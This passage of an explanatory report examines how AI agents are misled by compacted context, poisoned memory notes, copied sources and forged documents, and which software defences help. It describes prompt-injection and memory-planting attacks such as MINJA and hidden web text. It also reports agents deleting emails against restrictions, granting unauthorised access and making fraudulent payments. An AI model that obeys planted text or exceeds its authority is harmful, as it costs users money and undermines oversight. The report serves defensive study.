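Wang and colleagues tested a way to collect the restrictions automatically. A small model reads each of the user's messages as it arrives and adds any restriction to a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list kept 90 to 95% of the restrictions. The researchers also gave a model two responses, only one of which respected the restriction. The model chose correctly 93 to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, hardly better than guessing. The extra model took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of conversation.

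This extractor reads only the user's messages, so an instruction planted in an invoice can't get onto the list unless the user pastes it into a message. It would also miss the rule about telephone calls, which the payments agent reads on the policy page, so the software has to add that rule separately. The software also needs a way to remove a restriction once the user lifts it.

Some agents can delay summarising by shortening the context without rewriting it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a method that replaces old tool results with a placeholder and leaves everything else unchanged. On a software repair benchmark, it solved as many problems as summarising did, at lower cost. The user's instructions stay intact, but the agent must rerun a tool if it needs an old result.

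Keeping a restriction in the context doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox restriction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Withholding the delete tool until the user approved would have prevented these deletions.

### Memory has a writing step and a recall step

A stored note can affect every later run, while compaction affects only one. When an agent saves a note, a model chooses what to keep and how to phrase it. In a later run, often weeks afterward, software searches the saved notes for matches to the new task and adds them to the context. The agent that reads a note usually can't see the conversation or web page it came from, or the notes the search didn't return.

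When software writes a memory for an AI agent, it can record hearsay as fact. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), memory software rewrote a casual, uncertain remark as a confident statement with a date, and an agent relied on it to grant somebody access that nobody had authorised. The note's wording made a large difference. Agents almost never granted access when it contained the phrase "recorded but never verified". Naming a source had no effect, and a forged reference to an authority was as effective as a plain statement at getting access.

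*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tested whether stored notes preserve a source's standing by keeping the claim the same and changing who made it. The notes often preserved the claim but not whether its source could authorise an action, and agents then took actions that nobody with authority had approved. Shah and Kathrotia report that this happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested.

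An attacker can exploit both steps. If the payments agent reads a web page with a false phone number for a supplier and saves the number, the note remains even if the site's owner deletes the page the next day. The note comes back whenever the agent deals with that supplier, and it looks like part of the company's own records. Security staff who search the agent's latest context for the source of a wrong payment will find the note but perhaps no trace of the page.

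### How serious planted notes are

The best-known experiment on planted notes is MINJA, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The attacker had no direct access to the agent's memory and only sent ordinary queries, so the risk is greatest where several people use an agent with a shared memory. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, over 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and over 70% of attacks had the intended effect. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old.

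TechRadar adds that a January 2026 study of agents for electronic health records questions how far these figures apply in practice. The MINJA experiments produced them under idealised conditions, and there is little research on how such attacks perform in realistic use. One likely difference is that a hospital's agent might have thousands of genuine notes that match a new task better than the planted one. As with web pages, genuine material offers less protection when the subject is rare.

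*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Faizan, 2026), a demonstration published by the security company Forcepoint, describes a travel assistant that reads a web page with text hidden from human visitors. The text names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a useful fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake company.

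TechRadar's report presents the attack as already demonstrated on products such as ChatGPT and Claude, but Faizan's own demonstration is a short rule-based program that contains no language model and comes with a warning that it is only a concept. It explains how an attack could unfold but provides no evidence of how often a real assistant would save or use such a note.

### Remedies and what they cost

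**Each note should keep its source and date.** In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, agents distinguished much better between permitted and forbidden actions when each note had a label showing its source's authority. In one complete system, automatically predicted labels eliminated the unauthorised actions without reducing success on authorised ones. In *Manufactured Confidence*, however, naming a source had no effect, probably because the agent must infer from a name what it may use the note for, while a label can specify this. A note should therefore include both the source and an explicit statement of doubt. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which used invented workplace facts, also supports marking doubt explicitly over simply writing longer notes.

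As with retrieved documents, the company's software should set the label. No label can restore anything that the note left out.

Each note can link to a saved copy of the original message or page, because the live page may change or vanish. The company then has to store and protect those copies, some of which will contain personal data. A link is also useful only if somebody follows it. Salle and colleagues saved the full context to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but this didn't improve results on any of their benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

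People can use the links more reliably, but checking them takes time. In Arvan and colleagues' project, two reviewers opened the source of each of the agent's 507 findings. They took a median of 14 minutes per researcher, compared with an estimated 15 hours to assemble the record by hand. Both reviewers accepted or corrected 81.7% of the findings. Of the 93 that at least one of them rejected, 33 had a weak source, eight had no source and four had a broken or mismatched link. In some rejected findings, the agent had overstated the source's importance, for example by treating a newspaper opinion piece as expert testimony.

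Faizan proposes that software give each new note a risk score before saving it. An unfamiliar contact adds 30 points, a contradiction with an existing note adds 40, and a sensitive subject such as banking adds 20. A note with a supplier's new account number and an unknown phone number could reach 90 points and go to a person for approval.

A genuine change of bank would get the same 90 points. The score can help decide which notes a person should check, but it can't identify the false ones. It may also block harmless notes. Faizan's demonstration program uses simpler rules, under which an unconfirmed note that "the vendor prefers invoices as PDF" would score 50, enough to keep the program from using it. If a false note is already in memory, the true one will cause the conflict, so the reviewer has to check both.

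Shah and Kathrotia describe tests in which facts changed over time. Once earlier facts had reversed, memory systems that only added notes did worse than no memory, while withdrawing contradicted notes kept the agent accurate. But a note can go out of date without anything contradicting it, so notes need expiry dates too. Expiry dates are guesses, and a short limit makes the agent relearn things that were still true. A supplier's preferred file format might be safe to keep for a year, while a note about who is covering for a colleague should last only until that colleague returns. Faizan also recommends checking each note again at recall, which slows down every task that uses memory.

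The payments agent shouldn't store account numbers in its notes, because it can look up the current one in the supplier record. A useful note would be "On 6 October, an email asked us to change this supplier's account. Nobody has confirmed the request." If the agent finds a new number in the record on a later run, that note gives it a reason to ask who changed it.

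## Checking a claim against other sources

Suppose the payments agent finds the same new account number for a supplier in an email, the supplier record and a sub-agent's report. The match is no stronger evidence than the email alone if a clerk copied the number from the email into the record and the sub-agent read the same email. All three then depend on one message, and they are all wrong if a fraudster wrote it.

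### What agreement is worth

Odds show how much difference this makes. Suppose that before reading anything, the agent gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Suppose also that a report is three times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 3:

(1 : 4) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 : 4

The probability is now 27/31, or about 87%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, their content would be the same whether or not the claim was true, so they leave the odds at 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. An agent that mistakes copies for independent reports would be confident of a claim that is more likely false than true.

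Many reports fall between these extremes. Three clerks might each call the same person at the supplier and write down the number she gives. They could mishear her separately, but if she is wrong, all three will probably be wrong too. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models such cases. The table applies its model to the example above, with each report correct 75% of the time.

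| Correlation between the reports' errors | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 87% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 1 (copies) | 43% |

Builders often tell a model to count each source only once. This is right when a source's reports are exact copies of each other, but it discards evidence when they are partly independent. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on problems with two sources and three reports from each. The prompt gave the reliability of the reports and how strongly their errors were related, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer.

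When the errors in the reports were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exact answers without the instruction. With the instruction, they followed the rule precisely and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of 744 problems, but its answers improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies. Builders therefore need to test whether the instruction makes answers more accurate, not just whether the model obeys it.

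### Whether models notice copies

Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles that could have matched. Most of the copies came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndicated content.

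The researchers then showed four models reports from invented outlets about invented people. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
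| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation despite the note's instruction not to. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. It accepted 64% of claims with one report and none with three copies and the note, even though three copies are worth at least as much as one report. It treated true claims about invented people nearly the same way, so it wasn't detecting which claims were false. All four models are older.

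Software can remove copies before the model reads them, but rewording makes them hard to find. A text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited copies to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that the language model phi4 had reworded. Metales and colleagues added a second test, which checks how many of the names in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one. It caught most rewrites by models but only 17% of real articles derived from a shared source.

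With both tests running, phi4 accepted 9% of false claims spread by copies and 14% of those spread by rewrites, down from between 57% and 67%. When the rewrites included invented details, it still accepted 34%. The filter also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for one model and 10 for the other. It doesn't solve the problem of outlets that agree on a false story and each write their own version.

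### Tracing reports to their origin

An agent can check a claim in four steps:

1. **Trace each report to its origin.** Ask how its author knew. Useful clues include a news agency's credit, a quoted passage, the name of the clerk who entered a value, or the same spelling mistake in two documents.
2. **Merge reports that share an origin.** Count copies as one report, but keep anything that a later author checked independently.
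3. **Look for the source best placed to know.** Contact it by a route that the person making the claim doesn't control.
4. **State what remains unresolved.** If the agent can't establish where a report came from, it shouldn't count that report as separate confirmation.

The email, the record and the sub-agent's report count as one source for the supplier's new account number, because the number in all three comes from the email. An invoice attached to the email isn't independent evidence either, because the same sender supplied it. The supplier is best placed to know, so someone should call them on a phone number that was on file before the email arrived and that nobody has changed at a stranger's request. If nobody answers, the agent should report that the new account number comes from a single email and that the supplier hasn't confirmed it.

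Software should do as much of the tracing and merging as possible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the weight a model gives to evidence depends on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested models on reports that differed in their source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence and whether they shared an origin. Shao and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a model may recognise such cues without using them in its decision.

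### Different conflicts need different responses

When sources disagree, the agent first needs to work out why. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) describes several types of conflict in search results and the response each calls for. The table applies four of these conflict types to the payments agent.

| Kind of conflict | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated against current | An old policy page allows changes by email; its replacement requires a call | Follow the current page |
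| Answers to different questions | One document gives a total before tax and another gives it after tax | Give both figures and explain what each one means |
| Genuine dispute | The supplier says it delivered 500 boxes; the warehouse counted 480 | Report both positions without choosing one |
| Falsehood | A forged letter gives the wrong account number | Disregard the letter and rely on verified information |

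An agent that mistakes a forged letter for an update will prefer it to the genuine record because the letter is newer. A date can settle a conflict only between sources the agent already has reason to trust.

Short search extracts can also make compatible facts look contradictory. For a question about when Toyota first appeared, Cattan and colleagues found extracts with dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a car. An agent can resolve this better by opening the pages than by choosing the most common date.

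The researchers tested models on 458 questions, each paired with real search results and labelled by people according to the type of conflict in those results. With an ordinary prompt, the models responded appropriately 59.4 to 68.3% of the time. On questions with one correct answer, about 87 to 92% of responses included it, so the models often gave the right answer but presented it badly. For example, some described an outdated figure as one side of a debate.

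Telling the models the correct type of conflict raised the score by about 24 percentage points on average. In ordinary use, nobody supplies that label, and the models identified the type correctly in only 53 to 65% of cases. Asking them to identify the conflict before answering still raised the score by about 9 points. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode handled conflicting opinions correctly 73.3% of the time, up from 36.2%. When there was no conflict, it did slightly worse, dropping from 78.4% to 74.7%.

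Another model scored these responses, and its scores matched human judgements on 89 of 100 examples. The test also provides little evidence about falsehoods, because only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation.

### Telling the model about its sources

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested three ways to help a model judge the credibility of conflicting web pages. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets:

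- **Filtering** removed pages from unreliable outlets before the system chose which passages to show the model.
- **Weighting** added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score.
- **Description** placed information about the outlet beside each passage when the model answered.

The table shows accuracy on 611 claims when the models answered directly.

| Model | No credibility aid | Filtering | Weighting | Description |
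|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 71.4% | 71.5% | 67.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Mistral | 77.6% | 77.7% | 75.1% | 79.9% |

Description worked best for all three models, and weighting made all three worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that reducing an outlet's history to one number loses useful detail. Weighting can also favour a less relevant passage from a more credible outlet, as with the reliability weights for health pages.

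The gains are small, and high accuracy is easy to reach here because about 80% of the claims were false. A program that rejected every claim would have scored about as well as Mistral with descriptions. With descriptions, Llama 3.1 and Mistral also did better on a score that gives true and false claims equal weight. The researchers' automatic method for describing outlets without a rating did not clearly improve results further.

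Credibility ratings added even less in Liu, Halfaker and colleagues' *ConflictScore* (2026). Their method breaks an answer into claims and checks each one against every document. If some documents support a claim and others contradict it, the model gets this information and answers again. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When the model also rated each document's trustworthiness first, accuracy rose only another 0.16 percentage points, to 85.19%.

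The model wrote those ratings itself, so better ratings might have helped more. Across four models, feedback about conflicts corrected 37 to 74% of the wrong answers for which the method had detected a conflict, but it also changed 1.6 to 3.9% of the right ones to wrong. For example, when asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model abandoned the correct answer, that only importing and selling it are illegal, because several official-looking documents contradicted it.

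### Why source names seem to matter in some tests and not in others

These results seem to conflict with the tests of source names. Ge and colleagues conclude that ordinary retrieval systems treat every document as equally valid, but Schuster and colleagues found that models strongly favour information attributed to a government or newspaper.

The difference probably comes from what other information the model has. In Schuster and colleagues' matched tables, the source name was the only useful clue, and even there repetition could outweigh it. Retrieved pages also differ in relevance, detail and wording, and these differences can outweigh a name. A name that decides between two otherwise equal items may therefore have little effect when the items are very different.

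A test by Metales and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced the invented outlets with Reuters, AP and BBC News, which had almost no effect when the three reports were worded differently. Llama 3.2 accepted 34% of the false claims with either set of names, and phi4 accepted 95% with the famous names and 97% with the invented ones. When the reports were identical copies, the famous names lowered phi4's acceptance from 90% to 55%.

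Favouring a report because of the name on it is different from judging its credibility. A model may favour a report labelled "Reuters" without checking whether Reuters wrote it or was in a position to know. A builder can supply some of this information by having software confirm who published the text and by including a short description of that publisher beside the text when the agent decides. Tests of the description should use complete documents that differ in realistic ways, because matched items will probably exaggerate its effect.

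### True posts that suggest an unproven claim

An agent can check every source, confirm every statement and still reach a wrong conclusion. Hu and colleagues built an attack out of posts that were each true but together suggested something nobody had established.

They used Twitter posts about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. For each of 1,090 false or unverified rumours, GPT-4.1-mini built a misleading feed by playing a writer, an editor and a director. The writer selected true material and drafted a narrative. The editor split the narrative into short posts and chose their order. The director checked the posts against the source records and asked for changes until they were accurate and persuasive. The posts weren't allowed to present the rumour as established fact.

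One rumour was that police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The feed placed him at the scene near the start and later reported his death. An agent concluded that he had died first, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another case, a post about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned 13 people, and an agent assumed they were hostages.

Each of the 14 models first read the feed without knowing the rumour and reported its conclusions and confidence. The researchers then asked whether the feed supported the rumour, and repeated the process five times for each rumour. Twelve models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Models often accepted a rumour even after reporting high confidence in their initial reading of the feed.

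The arrangement of the posts mattered a great deal. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, feeds from the full process succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for feeds that one model produced from a single prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised acceptance rates by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points in the two small models tested this way.

These results don't cover the most capable current models. Some models may also have identified the real events and relied on information from training. Acceptance fell when the researchers used fictional names in newly generated feeds, but those feeds also differed in other ways.

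Hu and colleagues then looked for the posts that influenced the models most. In tests on six open-weight models, removing the most influential post reversed the model's acceptance of the claim in 15.5% of misleading feeds on average, compared with 4.8% when a random post was removed. But feeds that proved their claims also contained highly influential posts, so a tester can use influence to find the post behind a conclusion but has to read it to see whether it supports that conclusion.

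### Votes and judge models

Majority voting and a separate judge model both still accepted most rumours. When five runs of the same model voted on each rumour, the majority accepted 59.6 to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. The judge, which could read the original feed and all five reports, accepted 57.7 to 69.5%. It was DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

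The votes failed because all five analysts read the same feed, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the others. Their agreement therefore added little evidence, just as copied reports do. Their written explanations could also make the mistake more convincing to the judge.

Ge and colleagues found a different weakness when they had a model judge each passage separately and take a majority vote. Accuracy was 79.5 to 79.9%, almost exactly the same as calling every claim false. On a score that weights true and false claims equally, voting got about 46 out of 100, while direct answers from Llama 3.1 and Mistral got 66 and 71. If most of the pages about a true claim are misleading, a vote among passages will reject it.

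Voting is more useful when the voters have different evidence. For the payments agent, checking the email once and separately calling the supplier is much more useful than having five runs read the same email.

### Looking for direct support

Hu and colleagues also tested a monitor that asks whether any single post would prove the claim if the post were accurate. GPT-4.1-mini sorts the posts into those that prove the claim, those that merely suggest it, those that undermine it and those that have no bearing on it. Ordinary code then measures how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

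promotion = (g + s − u) / (n / 2, rounded up)

where g, s and u are the numbers of posts that prove, suggest and undermine the claim, and n is the total number of posts. The code limits the result to a range from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5 and no post proves the claim.

Suppose an agent reads a claim that an airport has closed. Of the seven posts in a feed, five describe delays and stranded passengers, one mentions a plane that has just landed, and one is irrelevant. The promotion score is (0 + 5 − 1) / 4, or 1, so the monitor raises an alarm. It would not raise one if any of the posts quoted an official notice of the closure.

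After an alarm, the agent received a warning that no post directly supported the claim. It could also answer "uncertain", which the original test didn't allow. Across four small open-weight models, the share of correct decisions rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with fictional names and new feeds.

The researchers can't tell how much of this improvement came from the warning and how much from the extra option. Cautious agents also had an advantage on the test, because 158 of its 238 claims were rumours. An agent that accepted no claims would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the version with fictional names, and lower on the original.

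The monitor's main weakness is that it examines posts one at a time. It found direct support in only 38.8% of the feeds built around true claims, so it can easily warn an agent against a correct conclusion. For instance, two altitude readings may together establish that a plane descended rapidly, but the monitor would count each as only a suggestion because neither establishes the descent alone.

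It can also miss a direct lie. It treats each post as accurate, so a forged closure notice would count as proof and prevent the alarm. The agent still has to trace the notice to its origin.

Business conclusions often rest on several documents. If a contract sets a price of £4 a box and a delivery note records 500 boxes, the two together show that the company owes £2,000 before tax, even if no document gives that total. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to list the facts a conclusion needs, link each one to its source and check the reasoning between them. In this example, the monitor would have to confirm that the contract and the delivery note refer to the same goods and that the price still applied on the delivery date.

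## Acting on what was read, and showing the grounds to a reviewer

A payments agent that checked every claim in every document before acting would make payments late, so the company has to decide which claims are worth delaying a payment to check. This depends on how likely a claim is to be false, how much harm a mistake would do and how good the available check is.

### When a phone call pays for itself

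Suppose Friday's invoice is for €40,000 and, in the company's experience, 0.5% of requests to change bank details are fraudulent. Paying without a check has an expected loss of 0.5% of €40,000, or €200. Calling the supplier costs €15 in staff time and catches 90% of frauds. The call prevents €180 of the expected loss, so it leaves the company €165 better off on average.

In general, a check is worth making if

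p × L × c > k

where p is the probability that the claim is false, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, c is the share of false claims that the check catches, and k is what the check costs, including any delay.

The company doesn't need to know the fraud rate precisely. For a €40,000 invoice, the call pays for itself if more than about one request in 2,400 is fraudulent. At a fraud rate of 0.5%, it pays for itself on any invoice above about €3,300. Even a smaller invoice may be worth a call, because the new account number stays in the supplier record and later payments will go to it too.

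A second check is worth much less. After the call, the expected loss is €20, so another €15 check that catches 90% of the remaining frauds saves €18, a net gain of €3. That gain depends on the second check catching frauds that the first one missed.

The probability should come from the company's experience with this type of request, not from the agent's impression of the email. A skilled forger writes a convincing email, so an agent that calls only when something looks odd will skip the call for the most convincing forgeries. The company's policy avoids this by requiring a call for every change.

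### Why the number can't come from the email

The 90% figure assumes that the clerk dials a number the sender couldn't have influenced, such as the one in the original signed contract. Otherwise the fraudster may answer, and the recorded "confirmation" may stop colleagues from asking questions later.

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If an attacker may control one source, and only one source gives the account number, the agent would see the same evidence whether the number was true or false, so no way of reading that evidence can make the payment safe. The company needs a "trusted anchor", the paper's term for information the attacker can't change.

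They use two anchors for account numbers: a list of accounts approved when each supplier signed up, and the bank's check that the account holder's name matches. In their tests, removing the approved list let through a fraudulent account with a matching name. A genuine new account won't be on the list either until somebody confirms it.

### Labels that software enforces

A fraudulent email might also try to make the agent do something nobody planned a check for, such as sending the supplier list to a stranger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the software around it. The researchers think that training models to resist attacks is useful but not enough on its own.

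*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that gives each piece of data an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted". When the agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was, so a summary of ten documents is untrusted if one of them is an outside email. Before the agent takes an action with serious consequences, FIDES checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data could have influenced the decision.

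On its own, this rule would stop the payments agent from paying anyone once it had read a single email, because its whole context would then count as untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. The software stores the email and gives the model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can then call a tool to forward "email 1" without reading it.

When the main model needs information from the email, it queries a separate reader model, which has no tools. The main model can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A command hidden in the email may make the answer wrong, but a yes-or-no answer can't pass the command on to the main model.

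The payments agent could have the reader classify each email as "invoice", "change of details" or "other". If the answer is "change of details", the agent opens a request for a phone call. A malicious email could cause a wrong classification, but it couldn't make the agent export the supplier list.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, another design from 2025, fixes the steps of a task before any tool results come in. A planning model writes a short program from the user's request, so an invoice read later can supply an amount but can't add a step. Other software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the company's rules at every tool call (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). The program uses a restricted form of Python (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

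The planner has to know what a tool's output will look like before the tool runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks didn't include this information, so the researchers had to add it. They also extended CaMeL to several agents working together. This version, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and tool data between agents separately, so a sub-agent's report doesn't reach the next agent's planner as instructions.

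Fixed plans suit work with predictable steps, such as paying this week's approved invoices, but not a request to do whatever an attached letter asks, because nobody can write that plan without reading the letter.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted attacks. The agents used GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases they thought were scored incorrectly. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

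| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Performance on the banking tasks dropped sharply because many of them told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks prevent. Some other failures happened because the model mixed up the names of stored items. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The version tested didn't force the reader's answers into a fixed form, so the results don't measure that feature.

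Hiding text can also lead to poorly informed decisions. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines because outsiders can write them. The model judged a payment suspicious from its size alone and changed the password without breaking any rule.

Later tests also found that CaMeL fails many ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Both results come from developers of competing systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL to run the test.

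Kairos, which enforces security rules at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system, seems to reduce task completion less. In one test, it cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, and the agent still completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defence. But during attacks, the share of users' tasks the agent completed fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. On another benchmark, attacks designed to get past Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time.

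A defence can also score perfectly on security by preventing most of the agent's work. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested one that chooses at the start which tools a task needs and removes the rest. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its work. Without the defence, the agent completed 86.6%, and 4.3% of attacks on it succeeded. Builders should therefore compare both attack success and task completion, preferably on their own tasks.

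### A false account number in a permitted field

All these designs limit what a document can make an agent do, but they can't establish whether the document's contents are true. Suppose the fixed plan is to read the account number from an invoice and pay the amount due. If the invoice is forged, the software runs the plan exactly as written and sends the money to the fraudster.

The company could add a rule that the account number must come from a trusted source, but the software would then stop every genuine change of bank along with the forged invoice. Pandey and colleagues tested a check modelled on the logic of CaMeL and FIDES in simulated payments, and it blocked every payment. The check was only a simplified copy of those systems, but the result shows the problem with judging a value only by its origin.

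Fixed answers, such as yes or no, are no safer in this respect. Suppose the main model sends the reader the question "Has the supplier confirmed the new account by phone?" If the reader takes its answer from a forged email, a "yes" can release a €40,000 payment. The main model should instead get the answer from a field that only the staff who make the calls can edit.

A better arrangement lets a completed check change the label. The new account number arrives as untrusted and stays untrusted even if a clerk copies it into the supplier record. After somebody calls the supplier and logs the call, the software marks that number as trusted for that supplier only, and the agent can use it.

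### When several sources agree

Pandey and colleagues show that an agent can sometimes accept a value because enough independent sources support it. Suppose an attacker controls at most one source. If two sources disagree, the agent can't tell which one is false and has to stop. If there are three sources and two agree, those two must be right, because the attacker could have changed only one. In general, with N independent sources of which an attacker controls at most k, the agent can always identify the true value if

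N > 2k

They tested this rule on five models that prepared payments from five documents. Each model did 80 runs, and in 54 of them one document contained planted text. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the text every time, but the other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed it every time. When an agent acted on one of those four models' reading of all the documents together, it made the fraudulent payment in 72 to 100% of attacks. When the model read each document separately and software applied the rule, no fraudulent payment went through. Zero fraudulent payments in 80 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4% for each model.

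The rule depends on the assumption that the attacker controls only one source, and few facts have enough independent sources. In a study of 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, about three-quarters of the listings relied on a single authority.

### What a signature proves

Pandey and colleagues also examined 450 packages on npm, a public collection of software packages. For 16% of them, three records seemed to confirm independently where the code came from: the listing on npm, a digitally signed record of how the package was built, and a statement in the code repository. But GitHub's systems had produced the signed record and hosted the repository. Anyone who took over the repository could forge both the signed record and the statement, so none of the packages had three independent confirmations.

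A valid digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. If a clerk types the wrong account number and the company's software signs the entry, the signature will still be valid.

A mail server can confirm that an email came from the supplier's domain, but a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox will pass that check. Signatures are still worth having because they rule out later tampering and help investigators trace where a false value came from.

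### Citations that work but don't support the claim

A person will often make the final decision on large or unusual payments, using the sources the agent cites. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) tested whether such citations are reliable. They had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. Their software matched each statement to its link, opened the page and recorded whether the link worked. A model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the statement.

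| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reviewer who clicks a link and sees a relevant page therefore learns very little about whether the statement is correct. When the researchers allowed longer research by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of statements that their cited pages supported fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many pages.

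The rejected statements include ones that the page didn't mention and ones that the judge was unsure about, so these figures don't mean that half the statements were false. The software also treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, even though the link may have been meant to support only some of them.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of checker. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran several automatic checkers on the same reports. The most lenient found about 3% of citations unsupported, and the strictest found 14 to 18%, partly because the strict ones rejected many good citations. Of the citations that one checker flagged, another accepted 60 to 80%. In *GANDR* (2026), an automatic checker gave each claim in legal answers one of four verdicts and agreed with law-trained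 reviewers only 45.8% of the time. Such tools can suggest which citations a person should open first, but their approval isn't enough to release a payment.

Account numbers and amounts are easier to check because ordinary code can compare them with the source. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system in which a model writing research papers must tag every claim with its evidence or mark it "unsourced". Software then compares each number with the tagged line of the experiment log. The system automatically deletes unsourced claims, which is reasonable for a paper, but in a payment request a missing source should stay visible and stop the payment.

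*DUET* (2026) includes reporting rules for research agents. The agent may cite only pages it has opened, not pages it has seen only as titles in search results. It must label estimates as unverified, and it must not claim that every figure is confirmed unless it has a source for each important one. A model may fail to follow written rules, but software can enforce the first one by comparing the links in a report with the log of pages the agent opened.

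### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

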